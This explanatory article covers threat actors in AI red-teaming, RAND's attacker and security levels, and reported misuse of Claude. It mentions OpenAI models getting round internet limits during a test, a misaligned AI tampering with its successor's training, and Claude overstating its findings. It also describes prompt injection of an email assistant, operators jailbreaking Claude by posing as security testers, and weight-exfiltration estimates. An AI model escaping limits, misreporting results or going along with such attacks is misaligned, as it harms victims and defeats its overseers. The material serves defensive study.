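# Threat actors in AI red-teaming, and the choice between in-house and outside red teams

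## What threat actors and red teams are

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The testers, known as the red team, may spend days trying to talk a chatbot into explaining something it should refuse to explain. They may also hide instructions in a web page that the system will read, or try to break into the servers it runs on. Their findings depend heavily on which adversary they imitate, because a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service attack in different ways. The findings also depend heavily on who employs the team, because the employer usually decides how much of the system the testers see and whether outsiders learn the result.

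Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the American government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because military red teams questioned the plan itself, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model that is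 already built. But AI red teams also look for harm to users, such as damage to their mental health, whereas red teams in computer security worry mainly about harm to organisations, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025).

A red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its account of a workshop on AI testing. If the team finds no weaknesses, that result covers only the attacks it tried, under the conditions at the time. The team's choice of which attacker to consider therefore matters a great deal.

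### Describing an attacker

A threat actor is a person, group or AI system that might attack an AI system or misuse it to cause harm. Stealing a company's data through its chatbot is an attack, while asking the chatbot for help in defrauding a pensioner is misuse, which can cause harm even when the software works properly. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers or watching accounts for suspicious behaviour. Testers concerned about misuse often measure uplift, meaning how much better the actor does at the harmful task with the model than without it.

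A threat profile describes one threat actor by motive, skill, resources, knowledge and access. A threat model is broader and covers who might do what to which system, by what route and with what harm. The threat model determines the scope of a test, meaning what the red team may attack, with what access, time and methods, and what counts as success. In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, CSET illustrates this with a bank vault. A bank that fears cat burglars should give its testers lockpicks and rope. If it is more worried about a smooth talker persuading a clerk to open the vault, it should give them personnel files, and lockpicks would only make them look suspicious. Testers with the wrong tools may find nothing and leave the bank believing it is safer than it is.

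Computer security already has a shared vocabulary for threat actor profiles. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format in which security teams exchange information about attacks. It grew out of a specification from the US Department of Homeland Security, and members of the standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). *STIX v2.1* (OASIS, 2025), a draft with corrections, lists twelve types of threat actor: activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation state, private-sector (firms that sell attack tools and services), sensationalist, spy and terrorist. A thirteenth value, "unknown", covers cases with too little information. The types can overlap and are not ranked. The accidental insider fits poorly, because the standard defines threat actors by their malicious intent and this type has none.

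A separate seven-level scale rates an actor's sophistication. Actors at "none" run tools without understanding them. "Minimal" actors use well-known scripts against well-known weaknesses, "intermediate" actors are proficient with toolkits that other people built, and "advanced" actors write their own tools but still target public weaknesses. From "expert" upwards, actors also attack weaknesses nobody has published. "Innovator" actors are well-funded teams that discover new weaknesses and invent new attacks, and "strategic" actors are states that can plant a flaw in a product while a supplier is still designing or shipping it. The scale measures skill at breaking into computers, so it fits AI only partly. A microbiologist who has never written code would rank near the bottom but might be the most worrying user of a model capable in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release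 Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) therefore lists prior knowledge of the subject separately from technical sophistication.

Skill is also distinct from money and people. STIX grades resources on six levels, from an individual through looser and tighter groups up to a government. OASIS explains that this scale is separate because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no money, while an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. An attacker who can wait a year can also try things that one who needs money within days cannot. Motive can suggest how long an attacker will keep going, since a vandal who wants fame, for example, may attack fiercely and then lose interest.

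Two further fields describe the attacker's knowledge of the system and access to it. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about how the system works, for instance the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot or the filters that screen its answers. Access ranges from a public chat window, to a staff account, to the model weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and alter it, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

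The last field is willingness to be caught, which profiles often leave out. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with AI models, gives it a separate column. A state that is found out faces diplomatic consequences and an insider faces prosecution, but an attacker who wants notoriety hardly minds being caught. Testers use this field to decide whether an attack that sets off an alarm has failed.

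### The usual actors and their motives

Curious users want amusement or a challenge, and most of them stop when they get bored. Fraudsters and extortion groups want money. Extortion groups typically lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, and they often divide the labour. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a profile of such a group, with about ten people and about $1 million, at the third of RAND's five levels of attacker. The group uses extortion software that another gang supplies, and specialises in breaking into networks through flaws in public websites and devices. It owns the infrastructure for an attack but starts with no access to the victim.

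Ideological groups range from activists who want to embarrass a company to terrorists who want to frighten a population. Insiders may act out of grievance or conviction, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them, and some do damage by mistake. Competitors want to copy what a rival knows. States want to gather intelligence, gain military advantage and sometimes commit sabotage.

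Recent lists of threat actors include one that STIX lacks, a misaligned AI, meaning a system that has developed goals its makers did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne fear that such a system could tamper with the training of its own successor, since AI companies increasingly let their models do research and write code. In their table, it has "direct internal" access, the same as an employee, and faces retraining or decommissioning if discovered. They judged that current models probably lacked the ability. The category has since become less speculative. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's models, whatever their motives, got round limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

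No single list of threat actors suits every system. Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals out of theirs because, they argue, secretly corrupting a model pays badly compared with theft or extortion. But for a system that handles invoices, criminals belong near the top of the list.

### One email assistant and three attackers

One of CSET's example threat models, taken from a real exercise, involves an AI assistant that can read, write and send a company's email and access its private data. An attacker sends the company a message with instructions hidden in it. The assistant reads the message, follows the hidden instructions, and emails out confidential data. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The same assistant needs quite different tests depending on who sends the message. The time and money figures in the table are illustrative.

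| | Prankster | Fraudster | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A ridiculous reply to post online | Money | One director's correspondence |
| Testers' access | An outside email address | Outside addresses, and a rented copy of the same assistant to practise on | A staff account, the assistant's code and hidden instructions, a foothold at a software supplier |
| Time | An afternoon | A month | Six months or more |
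| Budget | Nothing | Four people and $50,000 | A dozen specialists and several million dollars |
| Success | One embarrassing reply | The company pays a false invoice or loses its customer list, at a cost that leaves a profit | The director's mail leaves for weeks and nobody notices |

The prankster needs to succeed only once and does not care who sees him, so a test that imitates him is cheap and any member of staff could run it. The test would miss every attack that leaves no trace in a reply, because a tester looking for a funny answer has no reason to check whether the assistant also forwarded a client's file to a stranger.

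A trick that works on one email in 200 looks like a failure in a demonstration, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 emails can expect it to work about 50 times. A red team imitating a fraudster therefore has to count attempts and costs, while one imitating a prankster can stop at the first success. The fraud test would miss an attack by an employee with a grievance and a valid password. It would also miss thefts that bring in no cash, such as the theft of a draft negotiating position that only a foreign ministry wants.

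Testers imitating the state service get a staff account at the outset because a real service could bribe or blackmail an employee, which testers may not do. This test doesn't cover the other two. A team that starts on the inside and has to stay silent won't try the crude email that anyone could send, so the prankster may still get his screenshot. The test is also hard to buy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), commercial red teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and some stronger institutions, but no common standard exists for imitating the most capable states, and organisations often give their testers too few resources or forbid them to attack important parts of the system. If the supplier is off limits and the team has two weeks, the company has paid for something close to the fraudster's test.

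All three tests would miss harm that involves no attacker. CSET points out that tricking this same assistant into leaking data reveals little about the risk that it wrecks the company's systems by itself while working for an honest user. The tests would miss much more if the team tested only the language model, without the mailbox and databases connected to it. CSET found that most exercises look at a model in isolation.

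A company that never wrote down which attacker it chose to simulate could test its assistant only against a prankster with one afternoon, then announce that the assistant had been red-teamed. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions unstated, and wants them to commit to an attacker profile before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

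### Who does the testing

An in-house red team is made up of employees of the company whose system they test. They know the product and have access to confidential information about it, but they answer to managers who want to release it. A contracted red team is from outside the company, but the company selects and pays it. Companies also run bounty programmes, in which they reward members of the public who find and report flaws.

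An independent evaluator is an outside body that controls its own conclusions, whether or not the developer pays it. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, lets some companies cover its costs and does other assessments unpaid, but it never accepts payment that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. Developers see the report first and may identify confidential business information to be redacted before publication, but they have no right to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

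Charnock and colleagues note that most outside testers have worked through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model and read its answers. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Publicly funded government institutes also test models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the network, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

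The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the forum's member companies, mentions three reasons developers bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's claims, to add independence of method and to fill gaps in expertise. These aims interfere with one another, and confidentiality makes all of them harder to achieve.

The company that runs a system usually has the best evidence about it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a tension between access and independence, in which the evaluator who sees most may also have the closest ties to the company. Testers who work inside a company will come across trade secrets, some of them by accident, so the company asks for background checks, a right to redact, and a cooling-off period that limits how departing evaluators can use what they know. Charnock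 and colleagues consider such terms workable if both sides agree on them in advance and the right to redact stays narrow. Each term is reasonable, but each also gives the company some power over its evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that companies still control the terms and that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026. Staying outside also carries risks, because developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing that access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

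*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can test advanced models rigorously. A company looking for a competent outside evaluator therefore has few to choose from, and those evaluators have reason to want to be invited back. Proposed remedies for this dependence include paying for audits from a common or public fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish criticism. None of these would help with findings that are dangerous in themselves. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause harm and states whether the omission affects its conclusions, but readers cannot check that statement.

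How much this matters depends on the attacker. Anyone with an email address can run a test that imitates the prankster and publish the results. Imitating the state service requires the code, a staff account and a way in through a supplier, which only the company can grant. The public therefore has to rely more on testers the company agreed to let in when the attacker is stronger.

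## RAND's five levels of attacker and the theft of model weights

A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its chatbot, but it can't cut off a thief who has copied the model weights and runs the model privately. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the thief can remove the model's refusals by retraining the copy on relatively few examples. The thief also avoids the cost of training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

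RAND wanted to give developers and governments a common way to discuss how much security is needed to stop each kind of thief. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and drew up two matching scales, one for attacks and one for defences.

### From a hobbyist's attempt to a state's top priority

The scale for attacks has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes an operation, not a person or a group, so the same gang may run an OC3 operation against a victim it has studied for months and an OC2 operation against whoever clicks on a link. The table gives the upper limit of each level, using definitions that a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted unchanged.

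| Level | Team | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools and servers, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access (an insider has access but far fewer resources) | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
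| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies and burglars | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

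The fraudster who attacked the email assistant, with four people, a month and $50,000, would fall between OC2 and OC3. Insiders don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled researcher lacks a team and $1 million, but already has a building pass and a login. RAND put insiders together with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures differ. The budgets understate what states can do, since they count only the money spent on one operation. An intelligence service that found a software flaw years ago can use it again at very little extra cost.

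For each operational capacity, RAND defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against it. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that someone could plausibly claim it would stop most top-priority operations by such states. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5.

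To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights. With its experts' help, it rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for one operation at each capacity. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack that defence was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may have no protection against them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

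### The same weights under two tests

Suppose a company hires testers to steal its model's weights. A test at OC2 uses one capable person with a few weeks, $10,000, some personal tools and no existing access to the company's systems. The tester mostly looks for oversights. An engineer may have left a password in public code, or a researcher may have copied the weights to a poorly protected server for an experiment. A machine may be missing a patch released long ago. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which started with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a patch had come out.

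A company reaches SL2 mainly through routine security practices. RAND's measures for this level include storing the weights encrypted and only on servers, and requiring a physical security key from anyone who works with the weights. Staff devices must install security updates within about 7 days, and production systems within about 21. The security team also sends staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them.

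An OC4 operation could get round all of these defences. Prompt updates don't help against flaws the software's maker doesn't know about, and RAND assumes that attackers at this level have many of them. A physical key doesn't help if its owner is working for the attacker, perhaps without knowing it. A recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who finds the company too secretive, or as an opponent of fast AI progress to one who finds it reckless. The attacker can also train its own candidate for a job at the company, or pick up signals that leak from the hardware. From SL3 upwards, RAND advises assuming that attackers already have some access nobody expected. A useful test at OC4 therefore starts with somebody hostile already inside and checks whether that person can get a terabyte of data out of the building.

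At this point the size of the file helps the defender. For SL3, RAND suggests a server that holds the weights and can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. A thief would need almost 300 years to copy one terabyte at that rate. But a compressed copy or part of the model might be enough, so RAND advises companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which leaves almost 30 years. RAND also suggests that approved researchers might each get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. If nobody noticed, a foreign service that controlled ten of those accounts could take 100 gigabytes in ten months, within the year that OC4 allows, and the OC2 tester would never get far enough to discover this.

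For SL4, RAND recommends that hardware rather than software enforce the limit on output. It also recommends four independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3 and eight for SL5. A test at OC4 has to try each layer separately, including the guards and the locks, because a team that cannot get past the outermost layer learns nothing about the others.

A company worried about attacks by states still needs the cheaper test, because states also use forgotten passwords. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of research ideas rather than weights, and found that experts considered exploiting exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. If a team of elite specialists gets in through a leaked password in its first week, the company has paid a great deal to find a weakness that one person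 with $10,000 could have found.

RAND also calls for different testers at different levels. At SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, it asks only for a review by the company's own security team at least once a year. SL2 requires an accredited outside organisation to attack the system before the company may consider it secure, and adds a bounty programme. SL3 calls for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the design and the code, and SL4 calls for people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

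RAND considered only the theft of weights, leaving out tampering with training data and misuse of the model through its normal interface. The scale of attacks still works for other assets, but they need different defences. For example, a new training method may be short enough to explain in one conversation at a conference, which a limit on how fast a server sends out data would not prevent.

### Which thieves Anthropic plans for

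Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels. An ASL standard sets out the safeguards against misuse and theft that a model needs, given how dangerous it is. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Under the policy then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 had to stop theft by groups including hacktivists, organised criminals and corporate spies. The policy excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level backing and can build new attacks from unpublished flaws. This boundary lies roughly between OC3 and OC4 on RAND's scale.

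Earlier versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that security against the strongest states was "currently not possible".

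Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company itself plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The thief it has in mind depends on what the model can do:

- Some models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" by individuals and fairly small teams. It expects to meet this standard itself, by keeping its ASL-3 protections or improving on them.
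- Other models could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Here the recommendation to the industry is security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic's own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model.
- For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the recommendation covers attackers with the backing of leading states, as well as malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic again names SL4. For its own part it promises ambitious research into stronger security, and logs of all critical development work that AI systems search for threats.

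SL4 seems too low for the last of these cases. RAND meant it for the standard operations of leading states and reserved SL5 for their top priorities, and a model that could do the work of a whole AI laboratory would surely be a top priority. The policy could still require more than SL4, because it ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker who is not bound by a credible safety regime. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own. A red team that checked only the company's own ASL-3 commitments could therefore imitate only criminals and small teams, while one that checked the recommendations would have to imitate a state.

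### Finding a team to play the state

The commercial red teams that *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) describes can handle threats at RAND's OC3 level and some at OC4, often at a high price, but none can fully simulate OC5. Companies also often give their testers too few resources and permissions, and often have no way to make anyone fix what the testers find.

The paper has three authors who work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments. Two of them co-founded the firm and hold equity in it. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. These ties are a reason for caution about the paper's call for more and better red-teaming. The finding about OC5 is easier to believe, because a seller has less to gain from admitting that neither it nor its competitors can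 do the job. In the expert workshop behind the paper, a specification for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important priorities.

Such a specification would have to cover what companies now skimp on. It would state the team's size and expertise, the length of the exercise, and the budget in money and person-years. It would say explicitly that testers are allowed to run malicious code, deceive employees, try to recruit them (or simulate doing so) and break into buildings. It would also say whether the company's security staff know about the exercise in advance, since testing staff who have been warned shows little about whether they would notice a real intruder. The targets would include those that ordinary red teams may overlook, such as saved copies of a half-trained model or internal AI tools that an intruder could use.

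The specification would also cover what happens after the test. The paper gives the example of two weeks to fix urgent weaknesses and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a new test of the fixes. Testers would also report weaknesses they found but had no time to exploit, since a real service might come back to them a year later. The testers' pay and reputation would depend on finding many weaknesses. The paper warns that companies may reject rules that are too rigid, and that vague rules let a company underfund the exercise and still claim to comply.

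No ordinary team has the skills of an OC5 operation, so the paper proposes starting the testers off with an employee's credentials, full knowledge of the system, physical access to the site, and the kind of network access that an unpublished flaw would have given them. Such an exercise can show whether the company's inner layers hold, but not how long a real OC5 attacker would need to reach them or whether that attacker has methods unknown to the testers. RAND considers such methods likely, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

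Intelligence agencies are the obvious place to find staff for the team. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the US Intelligence Community test the security of AI companies' infrastructure, while private security firms try to poison the models themselves. RAND also expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Government testers would know from experience how a state attacks, but they might hold back their best techniques, because using an unpublished flaw risks exposing it and an agency may want to keep it for a real operation. The arrangement would also give one government detailed knowledge of how to steal from the company. The public would probably learn very little, since both the agency and the company would keep the findings secret.

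Other groups are working on the security standards that testers would test against. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives only a rough benchmark for SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that benchmark into requirements for AI data centres. Some of the people who devised the levels have called for a national effort to reach SL5, in an essay for IFP, a US think tank.

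### Whether AI tools make the levels obsolete

The same essay warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources, which suggests an objection to the whole scheme. If one hacker with a good model can do what took ten professionals in 2024, a scale based on headcounts and budgets will soon mislead its users. A company might prepare for a lone amateur and face one whose abilities are closer to a syndicate's. Both criminals and state spies have already used Anthropic's Claude in attacks.

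RAND's definitions can mostly accommodate attackers made more capable by AI, because they classify operations by capability. The names of the levels, such as "cybercrime syndicates", are only examples. Each level covers any operation "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the work of a given team. If a lone hacker with an AI model matches ten experienced professionals with $1 million, the operation belongs at OC3 and the company needs SL3, even if the company believed that lone hackers couldn't reach that level. On this view, a policy that lists kinds of attackers, as Anthropic's did in 2025, will go out of date sooner than one that specifies an operational capacity.

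The reply only partly succeeds, because the professionals have AI tools too. Ten expert attackers with a million dollars can do more now than when RAND asked its experts what such a team could manage, so the defences at SL3 may no longer stop an operation that still fits the definition of OC3. RAND cautioned that its scores described feasibility at the time and might change substantially. If AI lets criminals carry out an attack that only states could carry out before, the attack's score at OC3 rises above 1, and the matching defence has to move down from SL4 to SL3. Somebody has to redo the scoring regularly to keep the levels useful.

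More attackers also means more attempts, and RAND's scores apply to a single operation. If an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time and 50 groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. A company could therefore face a much greater risk of theft even if no single operation had become any stronger.

There is little evidence on which attackers gain most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated the effect in nine attack scenarios, several of them set at particular OC levels. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm by making attacks both more frequent and more successful, but they did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The researchers took many of their estimates from language models acting as experts, and they advise against using the exact figures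 for decisions. AI systems have also improved much since then, and the study's risk models predicted more harm as AI improved. Still, the results do not support the idea that AI moves amateurs up the OC scale while leaving other attackers' abilities unchanged.

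## Criminals and state spies who used Claude

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish threat-intelligence reports about people they have caught misusing their AI models. Red teams can use these reports to check whether the attackers they imitate resemble real ones. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two of the best-known cases: a criminal had used its model, Claude, for extortion, and a group of spies had used it to break into companies and government agencies.

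### The extortionist

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who carried out extortion using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes programs and runs them on the user's computer. In about a month, the operation reached at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal copied the victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than locking them as extortion groups often do. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within two or three days.

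Claude clearly did a large share of the work, though Anthropic gave no percentage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, helped the operator move through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also made decisions that a gang would normally leave to an experienced member. It chose which data to take, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

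The operator's skill is hard to judge. Anthropic calls the operator sophisticated. They gave Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing, and a complete beginner would have struggled to write that file. But Anthropic also concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team.

Anthropic also caught a much less skilled criminal that summer. Its summary of the August cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes someone who sold ready-made extortion software to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not build or repair the software's core parts, such as the encryption, without Claude.

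Anthropic didn't explain how it first noticed the extortion campaign. After finding it, the company banned the accounts, started work on a classifier (a program that screens traffic automatically) for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners. It also didn't report how many victims paid. Estimating the harm would require that figure, because a victim who received a $500,000 demand may not have paid it.

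### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It found signs that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

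People picked the targets, and Anthropic estimated from the speed and pattern of requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack for it and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures effort rather than importance, since the person who picks the victim and approves the break-in does little of the work but determines what happens.

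The group was professional and well funded, but it used few tools of its own and relied overwhelmingly on free software that legitimate security testers also use. Its engineers put their effort into a framework that let Claude operate these tools, divided the attack into small jobs and kept track of progress. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, counted 30 known techniques in the campaign. Dozens of attackers that the study rated as medium risk used about as many, but it gave this group the maximum risk score of 100 because the group had linked the techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself.

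Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms on defensive tests, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The sustained volume of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

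Claude often overstated what it had found, presented public information as a secret discovery, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results.

Security researchers quickly criticised the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does.

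Beaumont was right about the indicators. Anthropic's 13-page report names no victims and gives no technical traces, so outsiders could neither confirm the campaign nor search for it. Anthropic did include indicators for several of the cases it disclosed in September 2026. The day after publishing the 13-page report, Anthropic corrected its web summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The real peak was thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Anthropic's own account partly supports Tentler's doubt, since the automation had limited success, with a handful of successes among about 30 targets and frequent false findings. But attackers have since run more of their operations through AI, and the level of autonomy Anthropic described now looks much less surprising.

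### Copying a competitor's model

Some attackers want the abilities of the model itself, rather than a ransom or a third party's secrets. They can copy those abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without access to a rival's model weights, by asking the model millions of questions and keeping the answers.

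In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

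The people behind these campaigns were skilled AI developers, and their questions mostly looked innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with the reasoning explained, which many honest customers might send. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts were sending variations on the same requests at coordinated times, all aimed at the same few abilities. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its new model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

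The copying grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. One unnamed lab in effect red-teamed Claude before attacking it, testing over 12,000 requests that each used a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. It then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Another company, Zhipu, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model that it thought were less well protected.

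Other developers have described similar attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an effort, begun by early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) describes frequent extraction attempts by private companies worldwide.

Not everyone agrees that all this amounts to theft. Fortune (2026) described the line between such campaigns and standard industry practice as blurred. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because the accused companies compete with it and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Anthropic has stronger evidence that the campaigns took place than of how much they helped the copiers, since the quality of the resulting models also depends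 on work it can't see.

To test for this kind of attacker, a red team would have to open many accounts, collect answers for some weeks without being blocked, train a small model on them and measure how much the model improved. Testers who only checked each answer for forbidden content would find nothing wrong.

Some criminals have also tried to gain access to models. In the September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but it had earlier tricked one AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its passwords for several AI services. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through outside evaluators. A company that gives outside testers early access to a model therefore has to trust their security as well as their discretion.

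### New abilities or faster work

The largest set of observed cases suggests that most attackers used AI to do familiar work faster. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent used Claude to prepare tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, where an attacker has to adapt to what they find. All the recorded actions fitted an existing catalogue of attackers' methods, although the catalogue has no entries for an AI system that runs a whole attack by itself.

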